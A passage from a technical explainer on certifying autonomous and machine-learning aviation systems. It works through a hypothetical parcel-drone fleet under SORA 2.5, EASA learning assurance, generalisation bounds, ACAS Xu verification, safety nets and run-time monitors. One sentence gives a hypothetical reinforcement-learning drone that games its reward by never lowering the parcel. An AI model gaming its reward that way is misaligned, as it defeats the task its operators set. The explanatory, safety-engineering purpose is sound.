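| Nothing gives it when the situation requires it | The drone hovers over the garden until its battery runs low |
| Something gives it in the wrong situation | The network chooses the blanket, and the drone lowers the parcel onto the child |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The drone acts on a picture taken before a dog walked in |
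| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The winch keeps paying out line, and the slack catches on a fence |

The last step is to identify why each case could occur. The network misclassified the blanket as clear ground, and the supervisor received no alert. The designers could address the first cause by forbidding drops onto cloth, or the second by sending the supervisor a picture whenever something is lying on the grass. STPA is good at exposing gaps of this kind between the machine and the people around it, but it does not estimate how often they will matter, and its results depend on the analysts' imagination.

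ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, addresses the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough, and misuse that designers could reasonably foresee. The weakness may lie in the specification or in the performance, and it stays hidden until a triggering condition exposes it. The same distinction can be applied to the drone by analogy. A requirement to keep away from people the camera can see is a weak specification, because it ignores people under blankets. A requirement to choose dry ground is sound, but a network that accepts a pond covered in duckweed performs badly against it. Better training might fix the pond error, but detecting a person under a blanket would take a new requirement and probably a heat sensor. Foreseeable misuse might be a customer who runs out and pulls on the line.

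Engineers using ISO 21448 sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce the known hazardous group by changing the design or narrowing the operating domain, for instance by refusing drops in gardens with ponds. They then search for unknown hazardous scenarios until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The standard has no universal figure for acceptable risk, so the owner still needs to set a target.

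### Three ways to set the target

Designers of large airliners use a scale that permits a failure less often the worse its effects would be:

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10<sup>−3</sup> |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people aboard | 10<sup>−7</sup> |
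| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10<sup>−9</sup> |

The figure of 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight hour, or once in a billion hours, comes from old accident records. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of these accidents, or 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them. They also ruled that no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable.

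This scale suits the parcel drone's motors better than its network, because it sets limits only for failures and so has no figure for the blanket. It also measures severity largely by harm to the people aboard, and a drone carries none. Losing the aircraft might kill someone in a street or hurt no one. Regulators therefore have to decide again what counts as catastrophic for a drone, and their decisions are open to dispute. When EASA consulted in 2024 on limits for high-risk drones, several commenters called figures such as 10<sup>−8</sup> for a catastrophic failure arbitrary and too strict compared with crewed aviation. EASA replied that the limits followed from its target for overall risk. How the limits compare depends on the type of crewed aircraft, since American guidance accepts 10<sup>−6</sup> for the smallest piston-engined aeroplanes.

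For road vehicles, British and UN rules use the standard of a competent and careful human driver. This is stricter than an average taken from accident statistics, because the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. One UN regulation, for systems that keep a car in its lane, models this driver. When another car cuts in, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. This gives engineers a definite benchmark to test against, but only in a few situations on fast roads. For most driving, nobody has defined what a competent and careful driver would do or kept separate accident figures for such drivers.

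The standard also leaves open whether a machine must match the driver in every situation or only overall. An automated car might prevent hundreds of rear-end collisions because it doesn't get tired, but still hit a person whom any careful driver would have seen. For a parcel drone, it is also unclear which human to use for comparison. It could be a remote pilot flying one drone or the driver of the van that would otherwise deliver the parcel.

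In 2017 a German government ethics commission proposed that authorities should license automated driving only if it was expected to cause less harm overall than human driving, a standard called a positive balance of risk. Under this standard a machine may make mistakes that people would not, provided that it prevents more harm than it causes. Whether a system meets the standard depends on which vehicles it is compared with, since today's vans are more dangerous than vans with automatic emergency braking.

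A total also leaves out who is harmed. Suppose that delivery vans kill ten road users in a region over some period, and that drones doing the same work would kill six people in their own gardens, who had faced little risk from deliveries before. Drones would cause four fewer deaths, but that alone does not establish whether moving the risk onto these people is justified.

### The parcel-drone fleet under SORA 2.5

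The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is a method for drone flights that need permission but not the full certification of a crewed aircraft. JARUS, the group of regulators behind it, published the current version in May 2024 as *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). EASA adopted a European edition in a decision dated 15 September 2025, according to its *Corrigendum to Decision 2025/018/R* (2025).

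To limit the overall risk to people outside the operation, SORA allows less than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For mid-air collisions with crewed aircraft, the limit is one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly keep aircraft apart themselves, and one per billion where air traffic control does. JARUS chose these figures so that drones would be no more dangerous to uninvolved people than crewed aviation is.

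Published tables convert a description of the flight into classes, and the classes into requirements, so the operator does not have to calculate a death rate. For the illustrative fleet, we also assume that each aircraft is 2 m across and that its designer gives a maximum speed of 30 m/s. The classification uses the maximum speed rather than the 25 m/s cruising speed because a drone that is out of control might not keep to its cruising speed.

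| Step | The fleet | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ground risk before mitigation | Up to 3 m across and 35 m/s, over suburbs with fewer than 5,000 people per km² | Class 6 |
| Credit for shelter | Under 25 kg, with most people indoors | Minus 1, so class 5 |
| Air risk | Uncontrolled airspace, with nobody watching the sky | ARC-c |
| Assurance level | Ground class 5 with ARC-c | SAIL IV |
| Containment | Suburbs for 5.4 km around and no crowd of 40,000 or more within 1 km | Low |

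The credit for shelter is based on research showing that people spend at most about 10% of their time outdoors. EASA accepts a declaration that the drone weighs less than 25 kg as evidence that it will not break through a normal roof and kill someone. The credit does not apply over outdoor crowds.

Air risk classes run from ARC-a, where a drone would hardly ever meet a crewed aircraft, to ARC-d. The fleet's class here is the starting point for uncontrolled airspace in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Annex C*. An operator may argue for a lower class by keeping within a fixed boundary and using traffic data for that area. At ground class 5, the assurance level is IV for ARC-a to ARC-c and VI for ARC-d. Moving from ARC-c to ARC-b would therefore leave the assurance level unchanged, but it would lower the required standard for detecting and avoiding other aircraft from medium to low.

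SAIL, the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level, runs from I to VI. At SAIL IV, the operation should lose control less than once in 10,000 flight hours. If the 20 aircraft each flew eight hours a day, this limit would allow about one loss of control every two months. To support a claim to meet this limit, the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, each at a set level. The level reflects both how good a measure is and how firmly the evidence supports it, so an excellent measure with weak evidence counts as weak.

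Four of the 17 objectives apply at the high level: a competent operator, sound procedures, adequate outside services such as the mobile network, and an aircraft fit for bad weather. The other 13, which include maintenance, the radio link, crew training and the supervisor's display, apply at the medium level. EASA must also examine the design and issue a design verification report. At SAIL III the authority may accept a statement from the designer instead. At SAIL V the aircraft needs a type certificate, which is the formal approval of a design.

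The owner therefore has a strong reason to aim for SAIL III. A parachute that cut the risk from a crash by about 90% could reduce the ground class to 4, but the operation would stay at SAIL IV unless the owner also lowered the air class from ARC-c. It is easier to raise the level by accident. EASA suggests measuring population in squares of 200 m for flights up to about 150 m high, and the densest part of the route sets the ground class. One apartment block with more than 200 residents would take its square past 5,000 people per km² and the whole operation to SAIL V. In *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, Cernan, Denele and Markert object to using the maximum density, and give an example in which a single house pushes an area into a higher density band.

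The published figures also show that the classes are coarse. A drone of this size endangers about 65 m² of ground when it crashes. Assume 5,000 people per km², 90% of them under shelter, one crash per 10,000 hours, and that every impact on an unsheltered person is fatal. Multiplying these figures gives about three deaths per million flight hours, three times the target. The estimate falls to the target at roughly 1,500 people per km², a more realistic average for a route whose densest square sets the class. If the whole route lay near the top of the band, SAIL IV would not prove that the fleet meets the target.

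The containment result depends on how often a drone that has lost control flies away instead of crashing nearby. ARPAS-UK's *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025), a white paper from the British drone industry's association, reports a consensus among manufacturers and operators that SORA's flyaway assumptions are unrealistic and unsupported by real data. The industry would gain from looser rules, but regulators could settle the complaint about missing data by collecting data on flyaways.

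SORA's classes do not depend on how autonomous the aircraft is or how many aircraft the supervisor watches. JARUS allows the method to cover several aircraft at once but leaves collisions between two drones to a future version. The UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* lists multiple simultaneous operations among those that need a further application or a policy not yet released. The ground risk table measures what a falling aircraft could hit. It does not cover injuries caused by a drone that is flying correctly, such as one that lowers its parcel onto a child, so the owner has to address that hazard with separate evidence about the network.

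The target covers only deaths, and only those of people who have not agreed to take part. A neighbour's child would count, but a customer who knowingly accepted the risk when ordering might not. Injuries, such as a broken arm from a falling parcel, are excluded. Because the target is a rate, the total harm it permits grows with the industry. Flying eight hours a day, the 20 aircraft would take 17 years to reach a million flight hours, which corresponds to one death at the limit. A fleet of 2,000 would take about two months. The target also sets no limit on the risk to any one household, although people who live beside the depot, where every flight starts, have far more drones overhead than a customer who orders once a month.

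## Assuring the learned components

The parcel fleet's owner cannot rely on code coverage and requirement tracing to show that the network chooses safe places to lower a parcel. Unlike the battery rule, the network has no separate branches that a test could miss. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test can achieve 100% code coverage.

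Developers can trace a network's weights only to the photographs, labels and training settings that produced them. EASA wants every step from the source data to the finished data set to be reproducible. If a drone lowers a parcel into a pond, an investigator can use the record of those steps to check whether the source photographs included ponds covered in duckweed and how the labellers marked them. The record helps to explain the error, but it does not show that the network has no others.

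EASA's alternative is learning assurance, in which the applicant must also show that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, with requirements leading down one side to the code and tests leading back up the other. Learning assurance makes this a W by adding a V in front for the data, the training and the tests of the trained model. The original V then covers the software that runs the model on board.

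### Requirements and checks for the data

The applicant first sets requirements for the data. EASA's list of these requirements includes the data's origin, labelling, accuracy, resolution and protection from corruption. For the parcel drone, the owner might require two people to mark each garden photograph separately and a third to settle disagreements, because the marks are the only detailed statement of what a good drop point is. The owner might also require the photographs to be taken with the camera model that the drones carry, since EASA lists a change of camera between development and operation as a source of bias.

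A data set is complete if it covers every part of the operational design domain. EASA suggests dividing each condition into bands, so that the domain becomes a grid of cells, and counting the examples in each cell. For example, six bands of sun angle, four seasons, eight kinds of ground, three heights and three states of the lens would make 1,728 cells, and 100 photographs in each would come to 172,800. Five more conditions with four bands each would raise the number of cells to almost 1.8 million, and most would stay empty. Some cells should be empty because their conditions can't occur together, such as deep snow and a midsummer sun. An expert has to decide which empty cells are impossible and which are gaps in the data.

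A data set is representative if conditions appear in it as often as the drones will meet them. Representativeness can conflict with completeness. If one garden in 5,000 has a pond covered in duckweed, a representative set of 10,000 photographs contains about two such ponds, which is too few for training or testing. Adding 300 more makes the set more complete but leaves these ponds heavily overrepresented. The owner could keep the extra photographs and report the error rate for each kind of garden, then weight the rates by how often each kind occurs.

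Standard statistical tests can check whether simple features of the data, such as brightness or time of day, match what the drones will meet. They are less useful for whole images, because nobody can list every possible background.

EASA managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways of meeting such objectives. According to EASA, a consortium of Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried it out. The consortium studied the completeness and representativeness of data, generalisation, and robustness.

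The project did not produce a single test for completeness. EASA concluded from its results that engineers must assess each case separately with several methods, and that most cases need extensive expert work and judgement. One method reduces each data point to two or three dimensions and plots it to show clusters and gaps. Another identifies regions where the examples are so complex that the data set probably contains too few of them. A third compares data sets sample by sample, for example to check whether the test data resemble the training data. These methods can help experts decide where to look, but a gap in a plot may be a combination that never occurs, and the plot may not show gaps in the dimensions it leaves out.

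### Training and held-out data

Developers divide the data into training, validation and test sets. They use the training set to adjust the network's weights and the validation set to compare versions of the network, and they hold back the test set until the end of development. For safety-related uses, EASA expects the test set to share no data points with the other two.

Test data can be separate from the training data but still too similar to it to provide a fair test. If two photographs of the same garden are taken half a second apart, a network that has memorised one will probably do well on the other. The parcel fleet's owner should therefore divide the data by address, so that all photographs of a garden go into the same set. The developers must also avoid using the test set repeatedly, because if they test 50 versions and keep the best, its score will be partly luck.

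### A generalisation bound with numbers

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error rate on the data used to develop it and its error rate in operation. EASA asks for a quantified limit on this gap and gives a well-known formula, based on work that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in 1971:

G < √[ ( d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ) ) / N ]

Here G is the gap, N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of model is. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples for which the model could reproduce each possible set of yes-or-no labels with some choice of weights. A flexible model can fit its training data by memorising them, so the limit on its gap is higher.

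Suppose, for illustration, that the drop network has a VC dimension of one million and that the owner accepts a 1% chance that the limit fails. One million is a modest value for d, because the VC dimension of such networks grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, and many image networks have tens of millions of weights. With 10 million labelled photographs, the formula gives √(2,995,737 / 10,000,000), or about 0.55. A network that was wrong on 1% of its training gardens could therefore be wrong on as many as 56% of new ones. The owner would need about 124 billion photographs to reduce the 0.55 to 0.01, or one percentage point.

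EASA accepts that such limits are often too large for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. The formula is loose because it has to hold for any data and for every network of the given type, including the worst. It does not account for the similarity between gardens or for the tendency of training to find networks that work. A limit of 55 points is therefore not evidence that the network is bad.

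Held-out data give a much tighter limit because the formula no longer depends on the model's complexity. If the test gardens are a random sample, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)) is at most δ, where N is now the number of test examples. With 10,000 gardens and δ at 1%, the limit is about 1.5 percentage points. If the network chose badly in 0.5% of the test gardens, the owner could be 99% confident that it would choose badly in no more than about 2% of all gardens.

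At 500 deliveries a day, this would still permit almost ten bad choices daily, although most might do only minor damage, such as flattening flowers. The result also applies only to gardens like those in the sample, so the owner needs a new test set if the fleet expands from a suburb with lawns to one with paved courtyards and washing lines.

### Robustness and the target hardware

A network can perform well on average and still change its answer for trivial reasons. In a robustness test, engineers alter the test photographs slightly and measure how far the chosen drop point moves. They might darken a picture, blur it as vibration would, or simulate a raindrop on the lens. EASA wants the size of these changes to reflect the operating domain, so a drone that may fly in light rain needs raindrops in its tests. The tests should also cover unusual but possible cases, such as a low sun shining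 straight into the camera.

The last step is to repeat the verification on the flight computer. Developers usually train a network on powerful machines and then convert it for a small processor, sometimes with less precise numbers to save memory. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that differences between the two environments can introduce subtle discrepancies. A change in the eighth decimal place rarely matters, but it can reverse the ranking of two drop points with almost equal scores. Under EASA's guidance, the applicant documents every conversion and shows that it has not made the model worse.

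### A worked attempt: the helicopter weight estimator

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) applies these steps to a real component. Helicopters have no sensor for their weight, so operators add up the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload, and use a very cautious total. A better figure would improve terrain warnings and predictions of when parts will wear out. The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, trained a network to estimate the weight at take-off from 14 readings, including speed, altitude and engine power, each taken 25 times at half-second intervals. The team assumed that the safety assessment would put the component at Level C, the middle of the five software levels.

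No formula connects the readings to the weight, so the team could not specify the right output for each input and set statistical requirements instead.

| Requirement | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, as a share of the maximum take-off weight | Below 3% | 1.9% |
| Share of the variation in weight that the model explains | Above 80% | 84.9% |
| Average error, at the upper end of a 99% confidence interval | Below 3.15% | Below 2% |
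| Variation explained, at the lower end of the interval | Above 76% | Above 82.8% |
| Same output as the trained model, to the last bit | Every test input | Met in 8 of 9 configurations |

The team calculated the confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It drew 10,000 samples from its test results, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the figures for each sample to see how much they varied. A separate calculation showed that the test set needed more than 1,811 examples, and it had 2,110.

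For the last requirement, the team ran the network on two types of avionics processor with several compilers and number formats. The outputs failed to match the training computer's in one case, which involved an instruction that multiplies and adds in a single step. The instruction rounds once where the training computer rounded twice, so the last digits differed. A stricter compiler setting removed the difference. Because the outputs then matched exactly, the team could apply the accuracy results from the training computer to the aircraft's processor without repeating the whole analysis.

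The team also proved that no permitted input could push the network's internal values beyond the range the processor can store. To make this possible, it replaced some of the network's standard functions with simpler ones that cut values off at 0 and 1. It then calculated the smallest and largest values each layer could produce. The proof rules out numerical overflow, but it doesn't rule out wrong estimates within that range.

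The requirements limit the average error but set no maximum for a single flight. On a helicopter with a maximum take-off weight of 10 tonnes, an average error of 1.9% is 190 kg, and a few estimates could be much further out. Such large errors matter little for planning maintenance, where errors partly cancel over many flights, but they matter more for a terrain warning, which depends on the weight on that flight. The confidence interval does not show how large the error on a single flight could be, because it describes the uncertainty in the average.

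The team also left some gaps in the system for later. A simple rule marks an estimate as invalid when a reading falls outside the operating domain. A second learned model is meant to catch unusual combinations of normal readings, but the draft industry standard does not cover unsupervised learning, the method it uses to train on unlabelled data. Valot and colleagues call their results a good starting point for certification. Their task was easier than that of the parcel drones' owner, because their network takes 350 numbers and estimates one weight, while a garden photograph can have millions of pixels.

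### Formal verification and ACAS Xu

The evidence so far comes mostly from samples of inputs, whereas formal verification tries to prove a statement about every input in a given range. The best-known example involves ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system intended to replace the one in today's airliners, which often raises false alarms. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents.

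The designers of ACAS X modelled encounters between two aircraft mathematically and calculated a score for every possible piece of advice in every situation. In flight, the system looks up the situation in tables of these scores and gives the advice with the best score. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original tables need hundreds of gigabytes. Even after the designers reduced the horizontal table by a factor of about 180, it exceeded 2 GB, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

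Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time remaining before the aircraft come too close. Each network had 300 hidden neurons, in six layers of 50, and all 45 together took up about 3 MB. But the networks only approximated the table, and a wrong answer could turn an aircraft towards the other one.

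In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published a solver called Reluplex to check these networks. Each hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which neurons are passing on zero, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic, and a standard method can find out whether any input breaks a given rule. But 300 neurons have 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, combinations of on and off, too many to check one by one. Reluplex starts without fixing the combination, corrects neurons whose inputs and outputs don't match, and splits the problem into cases only when corrections keep failing.

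The researchers tested ten properties. One was that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for 42 of the networks. For some properties it found an input that broke the rule, and for others it ran out of time. Engineers can use the counterexamples to see exactly where the network fails.

The time such solvers need can grow exponentially with network size. Newer ones handle much larger networks by calculating approximate limits first and splitting the problem into cases only where those limits are too loose. The 2022 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these solvers, included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But a network's size is a poor guide to what a solver can prove about it. The competition's questions about large image networks concern tiny changes to particular pictures,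 which leave most neurons in the same state. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for aircraft collision avoidance that found no tool that could both scale well and settle every case.

For the parcel drone, a solver might prove that changing a particular photograph's brightness by up to 2% would not move the drop point. It could not prove that the network never chooses a spot with a person on it, because nobody can write that rule in terms of pixels. Rules could be written for ACAS Xu because its inputs were distances, angles and speeds.

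### Safety nets

Proving ten properties does not show that a network agrees with the table everywhere. A safety net therefore stores the correct answer wherever the network has not been shown to give it. In flight, the system first checks for a stored answer and uses the network only if there is none.

An earlier study, which Christensen and colleagues summarise, divided part of the ACAS Xu domain into 304,000 boxes and used solvers to check the network across each one. Boxes that failed went into the safety net. In their 2026 study, Christensen and colleagues used a simpler method. They ran their networks on every point in the table's grid and stored each point where the network was wrong. They used two simplified open-source systems based on early ACAS X prototypes: HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents.

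| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Average time per answer on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

With the corrections in place, both systems match their tables at every grid point. Because the developers have the complete list of correct answers, they do not separate training and test data. They train on all of it and want the network to memorise as much as it can. A network that makes more errors needs more stored corrections, which makes the system larger but no less accurate. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies EASA's objective on generalisation without any statistical limit, since there are no unseen grid points.

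The guarantee covers only the grid points. HCAS has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, about one every 9 degrees, and the system rounds each real situation to the nearest grid point. The original tables instead interpolate between points. The earlier study proved agreement across whole boxes, but only for fixed speeds and a single time value. An exact match also shows only that the system follows its table, so any mistake in the table remains.

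The savings in memory are less certain than the study suggests. Christensen and colleagues compare their safety nets, which take 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 223 MiB for VCAS, with the 4 GiB or more that ACAS X needs, but ACAS X covers far more situations. HCAS has about 2.2 million grid points and VCAS about 36.5 million, so a plain list with one byte for the best advice at each point would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB, less than the safety nets. The researchers estimate that tighter storage would reduce VCAS to about 20 MiB. They also acknowledge that a full-scale version would be much larger, since HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. The study demonstrates a way to guarantee correct answers, but it does not yet show that the network is worth using.

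A safety net needs a complete table of correct answers, so it suits networks that compress a known function. The parcel drones' owner has no such table for gardens, and could store corrections for known features, such as a pond at a customer's address, but not for a garden that no drone has visited.

### NPA 2025-07 and ED-324

None of these methods is yet part of a binding rule for learned components in European aviation. EASA took the first step in November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers supervised learning, which uses labelled data, and unsupervised learning. It leaves reinforcement learning, hybrid systems and generative AI for later. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*,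 EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to bring this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation. The agency's September paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities mentioned only the first proposal.

The matching industry standard, which will be numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is still unpublished. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August and September 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In October 2026, the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

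The draft standard covers the first V of the W: requirements for the learned component, data management, model design and verification. Existing standards such as DO-178C then cover the trained model. The first edition will apply only to Levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will also exclude Levels A and B at first. Certification of a collision-avoidance network at either level would therefore have to wait, even if the network had a complete safety net.

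The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) objects instead that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and pays too little attention to the finished product. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the deployed model's precision, expected error, confidence and sensitivity to small changes, for its behaviour inside and outside the operating domain, and for the completeness of the data. Many of these requirements overlap with EASA's. The FAA is right that a network can be bad even when its development is well documented, but how far an assessor can trust a test result also depends on how the network was developed. An assessor who sees only a 0.5% error rate cannot tell whether the developers had already trained the model on the test gardens.

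So far the FAA has worked from individual applications. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, proposed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company chose a Level D function because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on a way to show compliance. The agreement is a useful precedent for the paperwork, but it gives little guidance for a network that acts without a pilot.

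### Reinforcement learning, general models and learning in service

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A drone might learn in a simulator to hold a parcel steady in gusts, with a higher reward for less swinging. Assessors have no labelled data set to check for completeness, because the program's own actions determine which situations it meets. The reward replaces the labels, and a poorly chosen one can produce skilful but unwanted behaviour. For example, the drone might learn to avoid swinging by never lowering the parcel. Assessors also need evidence that the simulator's gusts resemble real ones. EASA added reinforcement learning to its guidance in Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, and EUROCAE plans to report by June 2027 on what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning.

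Large general models, such as the language models that may one day direct drones, are hard to assure at almost every step. The applicant usually buys the model from another company and cannot inspect all of its training data, so nobody can show that the training data excluded the test examples or trace an error back to a bad label. The model's range of possible uses is also too wide to describe as an operational design domain. An applicant could restrict the model to one narrow task and test it thoroughly, which would provide statistical evidence about that task but would not meet the current data requirements.

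The guidance does not cover systems that learn in service. EASA's 2024 concept paper requires the applicant to confirm that the system cannot learn while in operation, and the FAA intends to limit its first approvals to models that stay fixed after deployment. This is because all the evidence, from the error rate to the bit-by-bit comparison, applies only to the set of weights that was tested. If each parcel drone adjusted its network after every delivery, the fleet would have 20 different, untested networks by evening. The owner can still collect photographs from each day's flights, retrain the network on the ground and verify the new version before it flies.

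## Limiting the system while it runs

Even a well-tested drop network will sometimes produce bad decisions, and nobody can list those cases in advance. Run-time assurance pairs a complex component with a simpler, trusted monitor that takes over when the component is about to leave safe limits. *Realizing the Promise of Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Sarathy, Baruah and colleagues) describes the aim as limiting the unpredictability of learned systems rather than removing it.

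The arrangement has four parts. An untrusted controller proposes a command, such as continuing at 25 m/s. A monitor checks whether the aircraft could still recover after carrying it out. A trusted backup has a safe command ready, such as braking, and a switch passes one of the two commands to the motors. The backup's command only has to be safe, unlike the answers stored in the safety nets for collision-avoidance networks, which have to be correct.

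### The recoverable set and the switching rule

A drone 50 m from a boundary and flying towards it at 25 m/s has not broken any rule, but it may already be unable to stop in time. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore separate the states that obey the safety rules now from the smaller set in which the system can go on obeying them. Let A be the set of states that obey the rules, and let φ(t, x) be the state that the system reaches if the backup takes over in state x and runs for t seconds. The recoverable set is:

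R = { x : φ(t, x) is in A for every t ≥ 0 }

At each step, the monitor predicts the next state, F(x, u), that would follow from the proposed command u. The switching rule is:

- If F(x, u) is in R, send u.
- Otherwise, send the backup's command.

A system that starts in R stays there because the monitor accepts a command only if it leads to a state in R, and the backup by definition keeps the system in R. This proof doesn't depend on the untrusted controller, which could be a neural network or a person, so engineers can replace the controller without repeating the proof. The proof does require the model F to be accurate. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that run-time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the controller.

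For simple motion, engineers can write R as a formula. For a complicated aircraft, the monitor can instead simulate the backup several times a second and check that it reaches a state already known to be safe, such as a hover or a circle over open ground. The prediction becomes less accurate as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

### A braking distance for the parcel drone

A geofence is a virtual boundary that an aircraft must not cross. Suppose, for illustration, that a parcel drone flies straight at one at v = 25 m/s, needs T = 1 s to react and then brakes at a = 4 m/s². It can recover if its distance from the boundary is at least:

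vT + v²/(2a) = 25 + 625/8 ≈ 103 m

This figure assumes perfect measurements, so the owner has to add allowances for error.

| Allowance, each added to those above | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 103 m |
| The measured position may be wrong by 5 m | 108 m |
| The true speed may be 1 m/s higher than measured | 116 m |
| A tailwind may reduce braking to 3.5 m/s² | 128 m |

Delays matter too, since every extra tenth of a second before braking adds about 2.5 m.

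A larger margin protects against more errors but also interrupts more flights that were in no danger. Suppose the fleet makes 500 flights a day, and each flight heads towards the boundary once before turning away as planned. The distance from the boundary at which the turns begin is normally distributed, with a mean of 140 m and a standard deviation of 10 m. A monitor that brakes at 103 m would interrupt a planned turn about once every two and a half weeks. At 128 m it would interrupt about 54 a day, and at 150 m about 420 a day.

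The owner could move the planned turns further in or buy better sensors, but slowing down would help most. At 15 m/s, with the same allowances, the drone needs only 58 m.

### Simplex and ASTM F3269

Engineers call the version with a hard switch the Simplex architecture. Danbing Seto and colleagues proposed it in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely, and in 2001 Lui Sha described the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". ASTM turned it into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269, in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers run-time assurance as an alternative to evidence from the development process.

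*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes a draft edition of that standard, which adds an input manager to check untrusted data before the monitor uses them. The monitor, backup and switch must meet the assurance level that the guarded function would otherwise need. If a mistake by the controller could be catastrophic, these parts need Level A evidence, but the controller does not. An applicant could therefore use a network for which no Level A guidance exists, and update it without reopening the whole certification.

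The applicant must show coverage, meaning that in every condition in which the controller may operate, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a backup can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the applicant must add it or forbid operation in that condition. The parcel fleet's geofence has good coverage over open suburbs but perhaps not between tall buildings, where satellite positions are less accurate. The parcel drop is harder to cover, because no monitor described so far would detect a child under a picnic blanket.

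Designers must also decide when the backup returns control. If it does so as soon as the drone has slowed, the controller may speed the drone up again, and the two will alternate rapidly, which engineers call chatter. A latched design avoids this by keeping the backup in charge until a further condition is met, such as the drone pointing away from the boundary.

Monitors may issue conflicting commands. One might command a climb to avoid a roof while another blocks it because a helicopter is overhead. NASA researchers developed a design with several monitors and rules for when safety takes priority over the mission and when human life takes priority over the vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues point out that dealing with the most urgent danger first can still break another limit, such as when an aircraft crosses a geofence to avoid the ground. A single system that considers all the dangers together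 can find a better manoeuvre, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

### Correcting commands gradually

Control barrier functions replace the sudden switch with a limit that tightens as the danger approaches. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. The filter then accepts only commands that satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The safety margin may shrink no faster than a rate proportional to what is left of it, so it never becomes negative. The constant γ sets how late and how sharply the filter acts. The filter picks the acceptable command closest to the controller's command.

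If reaction time is ignored, h for the parcel drone can be the distance that would remain after braking, d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance from the boundary. If u is the acceleration towards the boundary, the condition becomes u ≤ a(γh/v − 1). With γ at 0.5 per second and the drone at 25 m/s, the drone may hold its speed but not accelerate when h is 50 m. When h is 25 m it must brake at 2 m/s² or more, and when h is zero it must brake at the full 4 m/s². A Simplex monitor would not intervene until the last moment, and would then apply full braking. The gradual filter brakes more gently but starts to restrict the controller earlier.

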